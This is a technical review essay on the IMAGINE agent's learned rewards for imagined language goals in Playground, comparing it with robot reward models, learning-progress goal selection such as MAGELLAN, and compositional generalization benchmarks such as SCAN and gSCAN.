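For a "grow" sentence, the trained attention vector selects the change in an object's size. This criterion doesn't include food or water, and the design makes it hard to include them. When the network scores the cactus, it receives the features of the cactus and the agent's body, but not those of the food next to it.

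Suppose the agent brings food to a red cactus. The simulator doesn't change the cactus's size, so the agent gets no reward. If the agent brings water, the simulator enlarges the cactus and the reward function returns 1. The reward function thus returns the correct reward in both cases without containing any information about what plants need. The environment supplies that information when the agent tries something, and this signal later shifts the policy towards water.

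The transfer works because growing looks the same for animals and plants in Playground, even though different things make them grow. If Colas and colleagues had made plants grow by putting out new leaves, the reward function would still have checked whether the cactus had got bigger. It would presumably also give the reward if the cactus swelled up for a reason unrelated to the agent. Neither happens in Playground, so the tests cannot distinguish "make the cactus grow" from "end with a bigger cactus". Most people would say that a bigger cactus had grown, so the learned interpretation agrees with the ordinary one in this case, partly because Playground is so simple.

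### Earlier answers to the same problem

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues separated what a sentence requires from how to do it in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), two years before IMAGINE was published. Their system, AGILE, trains an agent to follow instructions about coloured blocks on a grid. The reward model's positive examples come from a fixed collection of instructions paired with states that satisfy them. Its negative examples are states the agent reaches, which are assumed to be failures.

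That assumption becomes less accurate as the agent improves, because the agent fills the set of negative examples with successes and the reward model learns to reject them. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's states by the reward model's own score and discard the highest, which are most likely to be successes. They got the best results by keeping only the lowest-scoring quarter. IMAGINE avoids this problem by having a partner report successes, but the partner must report all of them.

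When Bahdanau and colleagues held out a tenth of AGILE's 990 instructions, the agent did as well on those as on the rest. This is an easier test than Playground's, because when a random tenth is held out, most pairs of words probably still appear together somewhere in the training set. The experimenters also had to decide whether a block in the top right corner is "above" one in the bottom left. They chose, arbitrarily by their own account, to require that the blocks be adjacent, and the reward model learned this meaning from the examples. If the examples had come from someone with a looser idea of "above", it would have learned a different meaning for the same sentence.

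Two of AGILE's results bear on IMAGINE. In one, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable after training. Success on instructions that mention a red square fell from 98 to 52 per cent, then rose to 69.3 per cent when the agent practised with the old reward model, which they had stopped updating. As with the plants, the instructions still called for the same outcomes, but the agent had to achieve them in a different way.

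The other result is that AGILE's agent learned faster than a similar one that received the true reward, even though AGILE's reward model had a false positive rate of 20 to 50 per cent early in training, depending on the settings. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the early false rewards gave the agent easier tasks to learn from. This is somewhat encouraging for an agent with an F1 of 0.64, but I would not rely on it heavily.

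AGILE keeps training its reward model on the agent's latest attempts as negative examples, which corrects the model's mistakes over time. IMAGINE's reward function gets no such correction for imagined goals.

In *Grounding Spatio-Temporal Language with Transformers* (2021), Karch, Teodorescu and colleagues extended Playground's language to space and time. They trained a classifier to decide whether sentences such as "grasp thing left of cat" or "was grasp red chameleon" are true of a whole episode. The second example means the agent held the chameleon earlier and has since let go. On sentences held out at random, the best networks had an average F1 of 1.0 for the basic language and 0.89 for sentences that mix space and time.

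Leaving out particular combinations of words gave more uneven results. The best networks did well on "grow" applied to plants, but those that let each word interact separately with the objects had an F1 close to zero on "was grasp", although they had learned "was" with other verbs. Karch and colleagues think these networks had tied "grasp" so firmly to the feature for a held object that adding "was" made no difference. An agent trained on that signal would be rewarded for still holding the chameleon, when the sentence requires it to have let go. Compressing the sentence into one list of numbers first, as IMAGINE does, raised one network's F1 on this test by 0.71. The same change made that network worse at "right of", so neither way of handling the words was better on every test.

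A third approach does not use a learned reward for sentences. In *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* by Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), an agent called DECSTR moves three blocks and describes any arrangement of them by nine yes-or-no facts about which pairs are close together and which block is above which. It first learns to reach all 35 physically possible arrangements. A separate network then learns to turn a starting arrangement and a sentence, such as "get red above green", into target arrangements. The reward is 1 when the blocks match the target.

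This network generated targets that satisfied sentences left out of its training 99 per cent of the time, and in 100 tries it found 90 per cent of all the acceptable targets for those sentences. When Akakzia and colleagues replaced the nine facts with block coordinates, none of the targets for new sentences were right. The success therefore depends heavily on people's choice of the nine facts. People can inspect DECSTR's interpretations before the agent acts, but it cannot express a goal about anything those facts don't cover, such as the colour of a block or its distance from the edge of the table.

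### Robot reward models and the wrong task

Recent reward models for robots work from video and accept ordinary English, and many estimate progress instead of giving a yes or no. If one of these has seen only successful videos with the correct instructions, it can do well by giving higher scores to later frames, whatever the instruction is. On a new task, it may then reward a robot for competently doing something else.

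Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, address this by also showing their model videos with unrelated instructions and training it to predict zero progress throughout. They also play parts of videos backwards, so that a robot picking up a cup seems to drop it, and train the model to lower its progress estimate. To test the model, they paired every video with every task description across 17 simulated tasks that were absent from training; a good model should give high scores only to the matching pairs. ReWiND separated matching from mismatched pairs more clearly than any other reward model in the comparison. However, the test tasks looked similar to the training tasks and differed mainly in the movements required, as closing a door differs from opening one.

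Even so, the range of ReWiND's scores varied from one new task to another, so Zhang and colleagues could not set a threshold for success as IMAGINE does. A person had to signal when the robot had succeeded. The model also gave poorly aligned rewards to a successful demonstration of two robot arms scrubbing a plate, although its training data contained similar instructions. Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of two-armed robots in most of that data, along with a poor view of the sponge.

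Near misses test a reward function harder than unrelated instructions, which are easy to reject. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) create near misses by keeping a successful video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is labelled a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short. This is the reverse of hindsight relabelling because it turns successes into failures. It resembles how an IMAGINE agent pairs each final state with the goals it did not achieve.

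Lee and colleagues used different original task descriptions for the training and test sets, and people checked every test example. Models scored each video from 1 to 5. The larger of their two trained models was off by 0.665 points on average, the lowest error of the 22 models tested. The smaller one was off by 0.845 points, which rose to 1.450 when they left out the altered instructions and shortened videos.

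Much of the test set was made by the same procedure as the artificial training examples, so this is weaker evidence for training on wrong tasks than it looks. On the part with robots' natural successes and failures, leaving the artificial examples out of training made no real difference (0.797 against 0.806). Lee and colleagues conclude that natural failures from a single type of robot are too narrow to prepare a model for the wider range of failures in the full test. Their result on physical robots is more reassuring. Training with the larger model's rewards raised success at moving a toy monkey from 5 to 50 per cent, and at opening a drawer from 10 to 80 per cent. When a person gave the rewards, success reached 75 and 90 per cent. Neither setting had appeared in the reward model's training, but with only 20 trials per task the numbers are rough.

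General-purpose models not trained as reward models can reward a robot for doing the wrong task. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot's progress at unfolding the shirt. The model wrote a program that measured how much the picture changed from one frame to the next, so any movement would count as progress. Another method, TOPReward, gave a real robot high rewards both for picking up an ice cream cone and for picking up a banana, although only one of these was the task.

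Memmel and colleagues address this by having a model describe the video without knowing the instruction. A separate call to the model then works out what success would look like and compares the description with that. The describer plays roughly the same role as the partner in Playground, who reports what happened whether or not the agent intended it. It does receive a list of objects, drawn partly from the instruction, so that it won't leave out something important. With GPT-6 Astra, this method beat all the specially trained reward models on the three benchmarks they used, so training on robot videos is no longer the only way to get a reward that depends on the instruction.

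Progress estimates have a related weakness within a single task. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dream2Reward* that an estimate may stay high after a robot makes a wrong move, because the scene still looks like a late stage of a successful attempt. Their model predicts how the scene should change next and compares this with the actual change, so it can penalize a robot that overshoots or stops.

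A reward model can pass all these tests and still depend too much on wording. Playground has a small, fixed grammar, so IMAGINE's reward function never had to give the same answer to two natural phrasings of one goal. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested for this consistency in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, using 2,390 robot videos and about nine rewordings of each instruction. In one case, a model gave the same video the lowest score for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and the highest for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl".

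The hardest rewordings turned a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse. With these rewordings, the general-purpose models gave some videos a failing score under one wording and a succeeding score under another. This happened with 16 to 61 per cent of the videos, depending on the model. The figures were 9 and 11 per cent for the two models that Lee and colleagues had trained, which had the advantage of training data from the same sources as the test. A single contradiction among all the rewordings of an instruction is enough to count against a model. Jeung and colleagues also had models pick the best of several attempts at a task. Among models with similar average errors, those with fewer contradictions picked attempts that had made more real progress.

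## How practising imagined goals changes what the agent can do

The reward function can detect when a red cactus has grown, but the agent relies on its policy to grow one. At first, the policy brings the cactus food about as often as water. Practising imagined goals lets the agent correct this.

### Training on new and old experience

Once the experimenters turn imagination on, the agent takes half of its target goals from the imagined ones. As the agent pursues a goal, the program stores every step as a starting state, an action and the state that followed.

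The policy has nearly the same design as the reward function, with its own attention vector $\beta^g$. A shared network $h$ processes the three objects one at a time, the program adds up the results, and a final network $A$ turns the sum into an action:

$$\pi(s, g) = A\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{3} h(s_i \odot \beta^g)\Big)$$

The sum matters for growing because the agent has to bring one object to another. The reward function can score the cactus without information about the water, but the policy has to combine information about both. Accordingly, the policy's trained attention vector for a "grow" sentence selects an object's position as well as the change in its size.

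A second network, the critic, learns to predict how much reward will follow from an action, and training shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted reward. Both networks can learn from steps the agent took while pursuing another goal, so the program can use hindsight relabelling. For each stored step, it searches 40 candidate goals, known and imagined, for one that is satisfied according to the reward function. These relabelled successes make up half of every training batch.

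Imagined goals therefore lead the agent to pursue new outcomes and let the program reuse old experience to train the agent on those goals. If the agent once brought water to a red cactus while pursuing another goal, the program can later count that step as a success at "grow red cactus". Colas and colleagues did not test the two effects separately.

### From half the test goals to three quarters

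Colas and colleagues ran each version of the agent ten times. They measured success on each of the 64 test goals over 30 episodes and averaged the results. They also compared the object-based policy with a flat one, which takes in the whole scene at once.

| Policy | Without imagination | With imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Object-based | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.10 |
| Flat | 0.17 ± 0.04 | 0.15 ± 0.05 |

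The object-based policy's improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001), but the flat policy's small decline could easily be (p = 0.66).

One kind of goal probably accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Even without imagination, the policy does very well on the 12 test goals like "grasp red tree", "grasp any animal" and "grasp blue fly", and it fails on the eight "flower" goals. The other 44 are about growing plants, where an agent that brings food and water equally often should succeed about half the time. Those rates predict an average of

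$$\frac{12 \times 1 + 44 \times 0.5 + 8 \times 0}{64} \approx 0.53$$

which is close to the measured 0.51. If nothing else changed, success at growing plants must have risen to about 0.83 to bring the average up to 0.76. An agent that never succeeds with flowers can't score above 56/64, or 0.875, so practice brought the agent most of the way to its ceiling. But what it learned was mainly one fact about plants, which 44 of the 64 test goals happen to depend on.

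The flat policy gained nothing, even though it trained on rewards from the same object-based reward function. One possible reason is that it receives the three objects as one long list, so what it learns about a cactus in the first position doesn't automatically apply to a cactus in the third. Colas and colleagues conclude that only the object-based policy can turn rewards for imagined goals into better behaviour. However, the flat policy reached only 0.40 even on the training goals, against 0.95 for the object-based one. An agent that often fails to grow a cat has little skill to adapt when it tries to grow a cactus, and an object-based policy that had learned equally little might not have gained either.

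### Learning that plants need water

Colas and colleagues call the agent's improvement on imagined goals "behavioural adaptation". Only water earns a reward when the goal is about a plant, so the critic gradually learns to predict more reward for fetching water, and the policy shifts towards fetching it.

The known sentences suggest that food will work for plants too, so generalizing better from them could not have produced this result. The agent has to unlearn that reasonable guess about plants while still using food for animals.

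Some agents began imagining goals after 6,000 episodes and others after 48,000, about halfway through training. Both groups ended up significantly better on the test goals than agents that never imagined any. The late starters show the effect of imagining goals more clearly, because the same agents brought plants food and water equally often before they began and brought water more often afterwards.

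### Feeding the furniture

Besides success, Colas and colleagues counted how often an agent did something that a person might take for deliberate, such as carrying water to a plant. For a set $\mathcal{I}$ of such interactions, their measure is

$$\text{I2C}_{\mathcal{I}} = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \sum_{t=1}^{600} \delta_{i,t}$$

where $\delta_{i,t}$ is 1 if interaction $i$ occurred in episode $t$ of the latest 600, and 0 otherwise. An interaction counts whether or not the agent was aiming for it. One set covers the training goals and another the test goals. An extra set covers bringing food or water to furniture or to another supply, which never achieves anything in Playground.

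Agents that imagined goals scored higher than agents that didn't on the test set and the extra set, and about the same on the training set. In other words, they tried to water plants and feed furniture more often, without neglecting what the partner describes.

The experiment's setup partly causes both increases. When an agent chooses "grow red cactus", the partner puts a cactus and water in front of it. An agent without imagination never chooses that goal, so it finds a plant and water together only by chance. The imagining agent would therefore probably carry more water to plants even if it were no more curious than the other agent.

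Trying to feed a lamp is sensible exploration for an agent that has never tried it. After a hundred failures, another attempt wastes an episode, but the measure counts it the same as the first. IMAGINE picks imagined goals at random and never drops one for repeated failure, so a high count late in training may simply reflect continued attempts at goals like this one.

### Better and worse ways of imagining goals

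Colas and colleagues altered the output of the construction grammar heuristic in four ways to find out which properties of imagined goals matter. One version dropped half of the imagined goals at random. Another added a string of random words for every imagined goal that was not a test goal. An "oracle" version produced all the test goals, including the eight about flowers, and nothing else. The last replaced every imagined goal with random words.

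| Imagined goals | Coverage | Goal precision | Success on test goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original heuristic | 87.5% | 45% | On a par with the oracle |
| Half discarded | 44% | 45% | Better than no imagination |
| Random strings added | 87.5% | Under 30% | No significant gain |
| Oracle | 100% | 100% | Better than no imagination |
| Random strings only | Near 0 | Near 0 | No significant gain |

(The figure of under 30 per cent follows from doubling the number of sentences that are not test goals.)

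Purely random strings failed, which rules out the explanation that any extra variety in the training data would have made the networks more robust. The original heuristic matched the oracle, which is more surprising. Judging by the published list of 136 imagined goals, agents with the heuristic spent about 21 per cent of their episodes on imagined test goals, against 50 per cent for the oracle. The oracle's eight extra goals didn't help because its reward function couldn't interpret "flower". The equal scores also suggest that the agent needs relatively little practice to learn about plants and water.

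In that case, lack of practice is a weak explanation for the harm done by the added strings, which lowered the share of episodes spent on imagined test goals only from about 21 to 13 per cent. Colas and colleagues conclude that the ratio of meaningful goals determines how well the agent generalizes. However, the added strings were also of a different kind. "Grow red lamp" is impossible but has a plain interpretation, while a random string may have none. If the reward function returned 1 for such a string in arbitrary states, it would train the policy towards arbitrary behaviour. An experiment that added only impossible but grammatical goals would have separated the two explanations.

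Unexpectedly, agents with half the goals discarded explored more than agents with the full heuristic, as measured by test-set interactions, though less than the oracle's agents. Colas and colleagues suggest that agents with fewer goals practised each one more and so mastered it more thoroughly.

In the same version, agents' success on plant goals they had imagined did not differ significantly from their success on similar goals they had not imagined. Both success rates were well above those of agents without imagination, so the benefit of practice spreads to goals the agent never practised.

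It is less clear how far the benefit of practice spreads. The test set has four sentences for each plant word. For roses, these are "grow any rose" and one sentence for each colour. If the program discards half of the sentences at random, it will discard all four only about one time in 16. An agent that missed "grow red rose" had therefore nearly always practised another sentence about roses, and probably one about plants in general. The comparison shows transfer between colours of the same plant, but it doesn't show that an agent that had watered only cacti would know how to grow a rose.

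### A partner who is usually away

Colas and colleagues also tested partners that provide fewer descriptions, running each version five times.

When the partner was present in a random 10 per cent of episodes, agents that imagined goals did about as well on the test goals as agents without imagination whose partner was always present. They did worse than imagining agents with a full-time partner. Imagining agents did better when the partner was present for only the first 10 per cent of episodes, outperforming even the agents that had a full-time partner but no imagination. Early descriptions from the partner presumably give the agent a usable reward function and a long list of known goals sooner, which leaves more time for independent practice.

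The agent reaches roughly the same level with the less talkative partner, which gives one true and one false description per episode, as with a partner that is present only occasionally. This holds even when the less talkative partner speaks in only half of the episodes.

### The partner's other job

These experiments reduce the partner's descriptions, but the partner also arranges the scene. Colas and colleagues describe the partner's absences only as missing descriptions and don't mention any change to how the scene is arranged. If the partner kept arranging the scene, the agent that practised "alone" still had someone to lay out the objects for every goal it chose.

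That help is substantial. If nobody arranged the scene, and each of the three objects was equally likely to be any of the 32 types in any of the three colours, only about one scene in 500 would contain both a red cactus and some water. An agent could rarely attempt "grow red cactus", however often it imagined that goal.

The partner's rule of supplying water for plants also reveals part of what the agent is supposed to discover about what plants need. The reward function interprets the sentence without outside help, but the partner has already set up the scene to fit the right interpretation.

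The same rule makes the result on plants hard to follow. According to Colas and colleagues, an agent without practice can't do better than 0.5 at growing plants, because it brings food half the time. But by their published rules, the scene for "grow red cactus" contains a cactus, water and one random object. If all types are equally likely, that object is food only about 3 per cent of the time, so an agent that brought whatever supply it found would nearly always bring water. The tests may have used scenes with both supplies. If they used the ordinary scenes, the unpractised policy must often have failed for another reason, such as not fetching a supply at all, and the policy learned something more basic from practice than that plants need water.

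To reduce the partner's work, Colas and colleagues suggest generating goals from the current scene. An agent in front of a cactus and some water could then imagine growing the cactus. Nobody would need to interpret the goal sentence in advance, but the generator would have to learn which goals suit which objects.

### Keeping the goals on which reward functions agree

IMAGINE chooses among its imagined goals at random, so "grow red lamp" gets as many episodes as "grow red cactus". Colas and colleagues propose two ways to improve this choice but don't test either.

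A filter could discard imagined goals on which several reward functions disagree. The program would run all the functions on the same stored episodes and measure their agreement on each goal. The filter would probably discard a "flower" goal, because the untrained weights for that word would differ between networks.

Agreement between reward functions would not rule out impossible goals such as "grow red lamp". No lamp has grown in any stored episode, so reward functions that have learned to detect a change in size will all return 0 for this goal in every state, which counts as perfect agreement. A practical version would need another rule for goals where every function always returns 0, and that rule might also discard difficult goals that the agent hasn't achieved yet.

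The filter would remove more of the incoherent sentences, which may have caused the harm in the experiment with random strings. But agreement between reward functions is poor evidence that a person would agree with them, because the functions all learn from the same descriptions. For example, reward functions trained on AGILE's examples would all apply the experimenters' arbitrary rule that one block is "above" another only if they are adjacent.

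Language models that write their own exercises have a similar problem with badly posed questions. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) describes R-Quest, a method that trains the model answering the questions to recognize and reject invalid ones, and rewards the question writer for valid and novel tasks. One small model kept improving over ten rounds of this training, with its best mathematics results in the last round. R-Quest also relies on agreement, because its training signal comes from the majority among the model's own answers. Mathematics questions, however, have answers that don't depend on anyone's intentions.

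### Learning progress

The other proposal is to practise the goals on which the agent is improving. Let $P_t(g)$ be the probability that the policy achieves goal $g$ after $t$ episodes of training. The learning progress over the next $k$ episodes is

$$LP_t^k(g) = P_{t+k}(g) - P_t(g)$$

The agent can't observe its future performance, so most methods assume that the recent past is a guide and use $P_t(g) - P_{t-k}(g)$ instead. Many also take the absolute value, so that a goal the agent is forgetting gets attention again. With invented numbers, the measure works like this:

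| Goal | Earlier success | Current success | Absolute progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Partly forgotten | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Mastered | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, not yet achieved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that samples goals in proportion to this number will soon stop choosing goals that involve lamps. But it will also ignore any difficult goal it has never achieved, because such a goal has the same record as an impossible one. Agents therefore usually pick some of their goals at random.

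An IMAGINE agent would have to estimate its success from its own reward function, which may be wrong about an imagined goal. If the function rewards an easy but unrelated outcome, the policy will learn to produce that outcome and measured success will rise. The goal will then show high learning progress, so the agent will practise it even more. Learning progress favours goals whose reward the agent can learn to obtain, even when that reward doesn't match what a person would mean by the sentence.

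### A zoo where four goals in five are impossible

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, tested learning progress on a large collection of language goals. Their environment, Little-Zoo, is a text version of Playground with longer chains of steps. To grow a lion, the agent must water a seed, feed the grown plant to a baby cow, then give the grown cow to the baby lion. This takes at least ten actions, and the agent is limited to 15.

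In Little-Zoo a goal is an instruction paired with a scene, and no partner adds missing objects. "Grow lion" is possible in a scene with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion, but impossible in the same scene without the water. Of all the combinations of instructions and scenes, 92 per cent are impossible. Gaven and colleagues used a share of 80 per cent in their experiments, and even that shows how much Playground's partner contributes by arranging each scene.

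They trained an agent on 25,000 of these goals. It uses a small language model as its policy, and a separately trained copy of the same model predicts the chance of success on any goal from its text. To estimate progress, the program compares the current prediction $C_t(g)$ with the prediction from an earlier set of saved weights:

$$ALP_t(g) = |C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)|$$

A separate record for each goal would contain too little data, since in 500,000 episodes the agent can try each goal only about 20 times on average. A shared predictor can apply what it learns about one goal to others. If the agent begins to succeed at growing carrots, the prediction for growing tomatoes rises too, so the agent may choose that goal before it has grown a tomato.

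With this method, called MAGELLAN, the agent reached at least 90 per cent success in every category of possible goal: grasping, growing plants, growing herbivores and growing carnivores. Growing carnivores made up only about 0.1 per cent of the goals. Agents that chose goals at random, or tracked progress separately for each goal, did not master all four categories. Agents using another method mastered them faster than MAGELLAN, but people first had to sort the goals into categories and put all the impossible ones in a separate group.

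Gaven and colleagues also tested the predictions on goals that the agent had never practised. They took the difference between predicted and actual success, averaged over training:

| Unseen goals | MAGELLAN | Categories supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.11 | 0.09 |

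An error of 0.30 is large for a probability. Both methods overestimated how well the agent would do on unfamiliar carnivore goals. The predictions were good on the other goals, and the predictor's internal encodings captured part of why goals fail, grouping many impossible goals by the missing object, such as water or a plant. When the predictor used the language model's original encodings without adjusting them, the agent never got beyond growing plants.

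MAGELLAN would be a natural way to stop an IMAGINE agent from feeding lamps, but these experiments didn't combine the two. The agent receives its goals from a prepared list. Little-Zoo's code checks whether it has achieved them, so all measured progress is real. With imagined goals and a learned reward function, the predictor would learn to predict the reward function's outputs, including its errors.

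*HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) uses MAGELLAN to choose goals in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. A language model breaks each goal into smaller ones that a second, faster network can already carry out. Whenever this works, the whole sequence becomes training data for the fast network, which can eventually achieve the larger goal directly. After practising "collect wood", the agent succeeded at "collect 4 woods" 91 per cent of the time without further practice, against 7 to 55 per cent for three other methods. It succeeded at "make wood sword", which it had not practised either, 40 per cent of the time, with large differences between runs. Here too, the goals and the rewards came from outside the agent.

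### Progress towards what?

Even with accurate rewards, always choosing the goal with the most learning progress is not generally the best policy. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* identifies three conditions that together would make it the best: all goals are equally important, practising one does not affect performance on the others, and practising one does not change how much the agent can learn later. The second condition fails in IMAGINE, where practising one plant goal helps with others. The first fails whenever a person cares about some goals more than others.

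Unequal importance is easy to add if someone supplies the numbers. With a weight $w(g)$ for each goal, and the other two conditions still in place, the agent should choose

$$g^* = \arg\max_g \; w(g)\, \mathbb{E}[LP(g)]$$

where the expected progress is what the agent would gain on $g$ by practising it next. But nothing in the agent's record of successes and failures reveals the weights. They have to come from a person, or from something that stands in for one.

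How practising one goal affects another is harder to estimate, so the method uses a language model's general knowledge. Before training, the language model predicts which of 256 Craftax goals would help with which others, and which skills would show that the agent is ready for a new goal. The agent combines these predictions with its measured progress. For example, when the only goal that mattered was to hold at least 64 pieces of wood, the agent practised collecting smaller amounts first.

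This partly solved the problem of goals that the agent has never achieved. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents reached the dungeon 44 per cent of the time, collected the wood 17 per cent of the time and placed a furnace 79 per cent of the time. With learning progress weighted only by importance, the figures were 2, 0 and 0 per cent. Agents that practised only the target goal never succeeded. On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the language model's judgements sped up learning but hardly changed the final result.

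The advantage was smaller when all 256 goals counted equally. Average success rose from 25.5 to 31.3 per cent for an agent that could reuse behaviour it had learned for other goals. An agent without that ability had lost its early lead by the end of training.

Two other methods from 2026 measure usefulness against problems that the designers care about. Both involve one model that writes tasks and another that learns from them. *CompassPlay* (2026) points out that the learner's success rate can identify tasks of suitable difficulty, but not whether training on them would help with anything else. *Socratic-SWE* (2026), which trains agents to repair software, adds that many hard tasks are hard for irrelevant reasons, such as obscure background knowledge. Both methods compare gradients, the directions in which training would change the learner's weights. If a new task would change them in nearly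 the same direction as the reference problems, its author gets a high reward. In *Socratic-SWE* the reward is

$$R(\tau) = V(\tau) \cdot \cos(g_\tau, G)$$

where $V$ checks that task $\tau$ is valid, $g_\tau$ is the task's gradient, and $G$ is the gradient for the validation problems.

If a person named some goals that matter, an IMAGINE agent could use the same idea and prefer imagined goals that help with them. The person's priorities would then affect which goals the agent chose, but not how it interpreted them. If the reward function rewarded the wrong outcome for "grow red cactus", but practising that outcome happened to build a useful skill, the goal would still score well.

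*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to whether a language model could supply the priorities instead of a person. It compared the choices of five models with those of 175 people. In each of 144 rounds, the player picked one of six potions to brew and then guessed its recipe. Some recipes needed two ingredients and others four, and some potions shared a hidden structure, so working out one recipe made another easier. Nobody received extra payment or credit for learning the recipes.

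People gradually explored and learned different potions, and their approaches varied. Most of the models either found one recipe and kept brewing it or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model were similar. Asking models to reason step by step, or to answer as a university student, helped only a little. The five models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may choose differently. However, GPT-5.4 also behaved differently from people when it played the on-screen version.

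An agent guided by learning progress would have moved on from a potion it could already brew every time, because it had no more progress to make. In this respect, it might resemble people more than the models did. Gaven and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who were free to choose between activities tracked their own progress and used it to decide what to do next.

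## When other agents understand new combinations of known words

Language is easy to learn in Playground because the objects have clear-cut features and the grammar is tiny. An agent that uses a camera or a richer language might generalize less well. Most of the evidence comes from systems for which experimenters wrote the commands and supplied the right actions or rewards during training. These systems never had to judge whether they had achieved a goal they set themselves, so their errors show how hard new combinations are even without that problem.

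### A command that appears only on its own

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", and that neural networks lack this systematicity. In *Generalization without Systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) tested the argument with SCAN, the set of commands and action strings on which Andreas later tried GECA. SCAN contains 20,910 commands made from 13 words.

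They trained recurrent networks, which take in a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time. After training on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network translated 99.8 per cent of the rest correctly. Training on a random 4 per cent still gave about 93 per cent accuracy. But when the test commands required longer strings of actions than any in training, the best network got only 20.8 per cent right.

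The networks did worst on "jump". When training included "jump" only as a command on its own, no network got more than 1.2 per cent of the longer "jump" commands right. When Lake and Baroni did the same with "turn left", the best network got 90.3 per cent right. This is probably because turning left is also part of the translations of other commands, such as "walk left", while jumping appears only in the translation of "jump" itself. One network's internal codes fit this explanation, since its code for "run" was close to those for "look" and "walk", but its code for "jump" was not close to anything.

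Even the successful networks had not learned a rule that a person would recognize. One translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. The networks also improved gradually as Lake and Baroni added longer "jump" commands to the training data, whereas someone who had learned what "twice" means would presumably not need these examples. Accuracy on the remaining longer commands was 38.3 per cent after 8 examples, 77.8 after 16 and 88.4 after 32.

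No known word in Playground is as isolated as "jump". The partner uses "cactus" only after "grasp", but does so in several sentences. The reward function also has to check scenes that contain cacti against every other known sentence.

Some systems now do well on SCAN. The language model T5 scored nearly perfectly on the "jump" test, and *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.59 per cent on SCAN as a whole for a system trained on randomly generated grammars. But in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), small Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) trained only on SCAN's own examples still got none of the "jump" commands right. What a network has learned beforehand seems to matter more than its type.

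### Measuring how new a combination is

The "jump" test and the test of longer commands both contain new combinations, but it isn't obvious which contains more. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019). They call the basic elements of a sentence atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. If the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a good test question is "Who produced Inception?", which has familiar atoms in a new compound.

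A fair test should therefore have nearly the same mix of atoms as the training data and a very different mix of compounds. Let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ in the training data and $q_k$ its share in the test. The divergence between the two is

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. With the low value, compound divergence depends mostly on whether a compound appears in training at all. Suppose every test sentence uses the same compound. If that compound never appears in training, the divergence is 1. If it makes up 1 per cent of the training data, the divergence falls to $1 - 0.01^{0.1} \approx 0.37$. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, it would still be 0.9.

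A random division of SCAN has a compound divergence of 0.05, and the test of longer commands has one of 0.44. Keysers and colleagues raised it to about 0.74. They also built a larger test, CFQ, with 239,357 questions paired with database queries, such as which costume designer of *E.T.* married the cinematographer of *Mannequin*. All three types of network they tried failed on the divisions with the highest compound divergence, and accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) still uses these divisions to train and test language models.

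By this standard, the average score on Playground's test goals doesn't isolate how well IMAGINE handles new combinations, because the test goals differ from the training goals in their atoms as well as their compounds. None of the test goals uses "go", for example, and some use the unfamiliar word "flower".

### When the right actions depend on the scene

A SCAN command always has the same translation, but an agent that acts on language must also consider its surroundings. *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* (2020) introduced gSCAN, which pairs each command with a grid of objects, so the same command can require a different route in each scene.

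*Think before you act* (2020) recounts that the first two methods researchers tried on gSCAN, a standard network and GECA, failed most of its tests. GECA recombines commands along with their action strings, which presumably helps less when the right actions also depend on where things are.

A year later, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) found in *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN* that a general-purpose Transformer, with only an added mechanism for relating words to parts of the grid, did well on most of the tests and beat the systems designed for them. Many of the remaining errors had to do with the language and would have arisen even without a scene. The models also needed a great deal of data for such a narrow set of commands. One of the harder gSCAN tests combines "pull" with "while spinning", and Spilsbury and colleagues later tried their generated examples on it.

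SCAN and gSCAN may be too easy in another way. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, argue that a SCAN command already gives the actions and their order, and that in gSCAN the route is usually clear once the agent has found the target. In their own task, a Transformer is given two boards of digits and must produce a series of moves that turns the first into the second. Each move shifts a row or column, or rotates a small block, so later moves can partly undo earlier ones.

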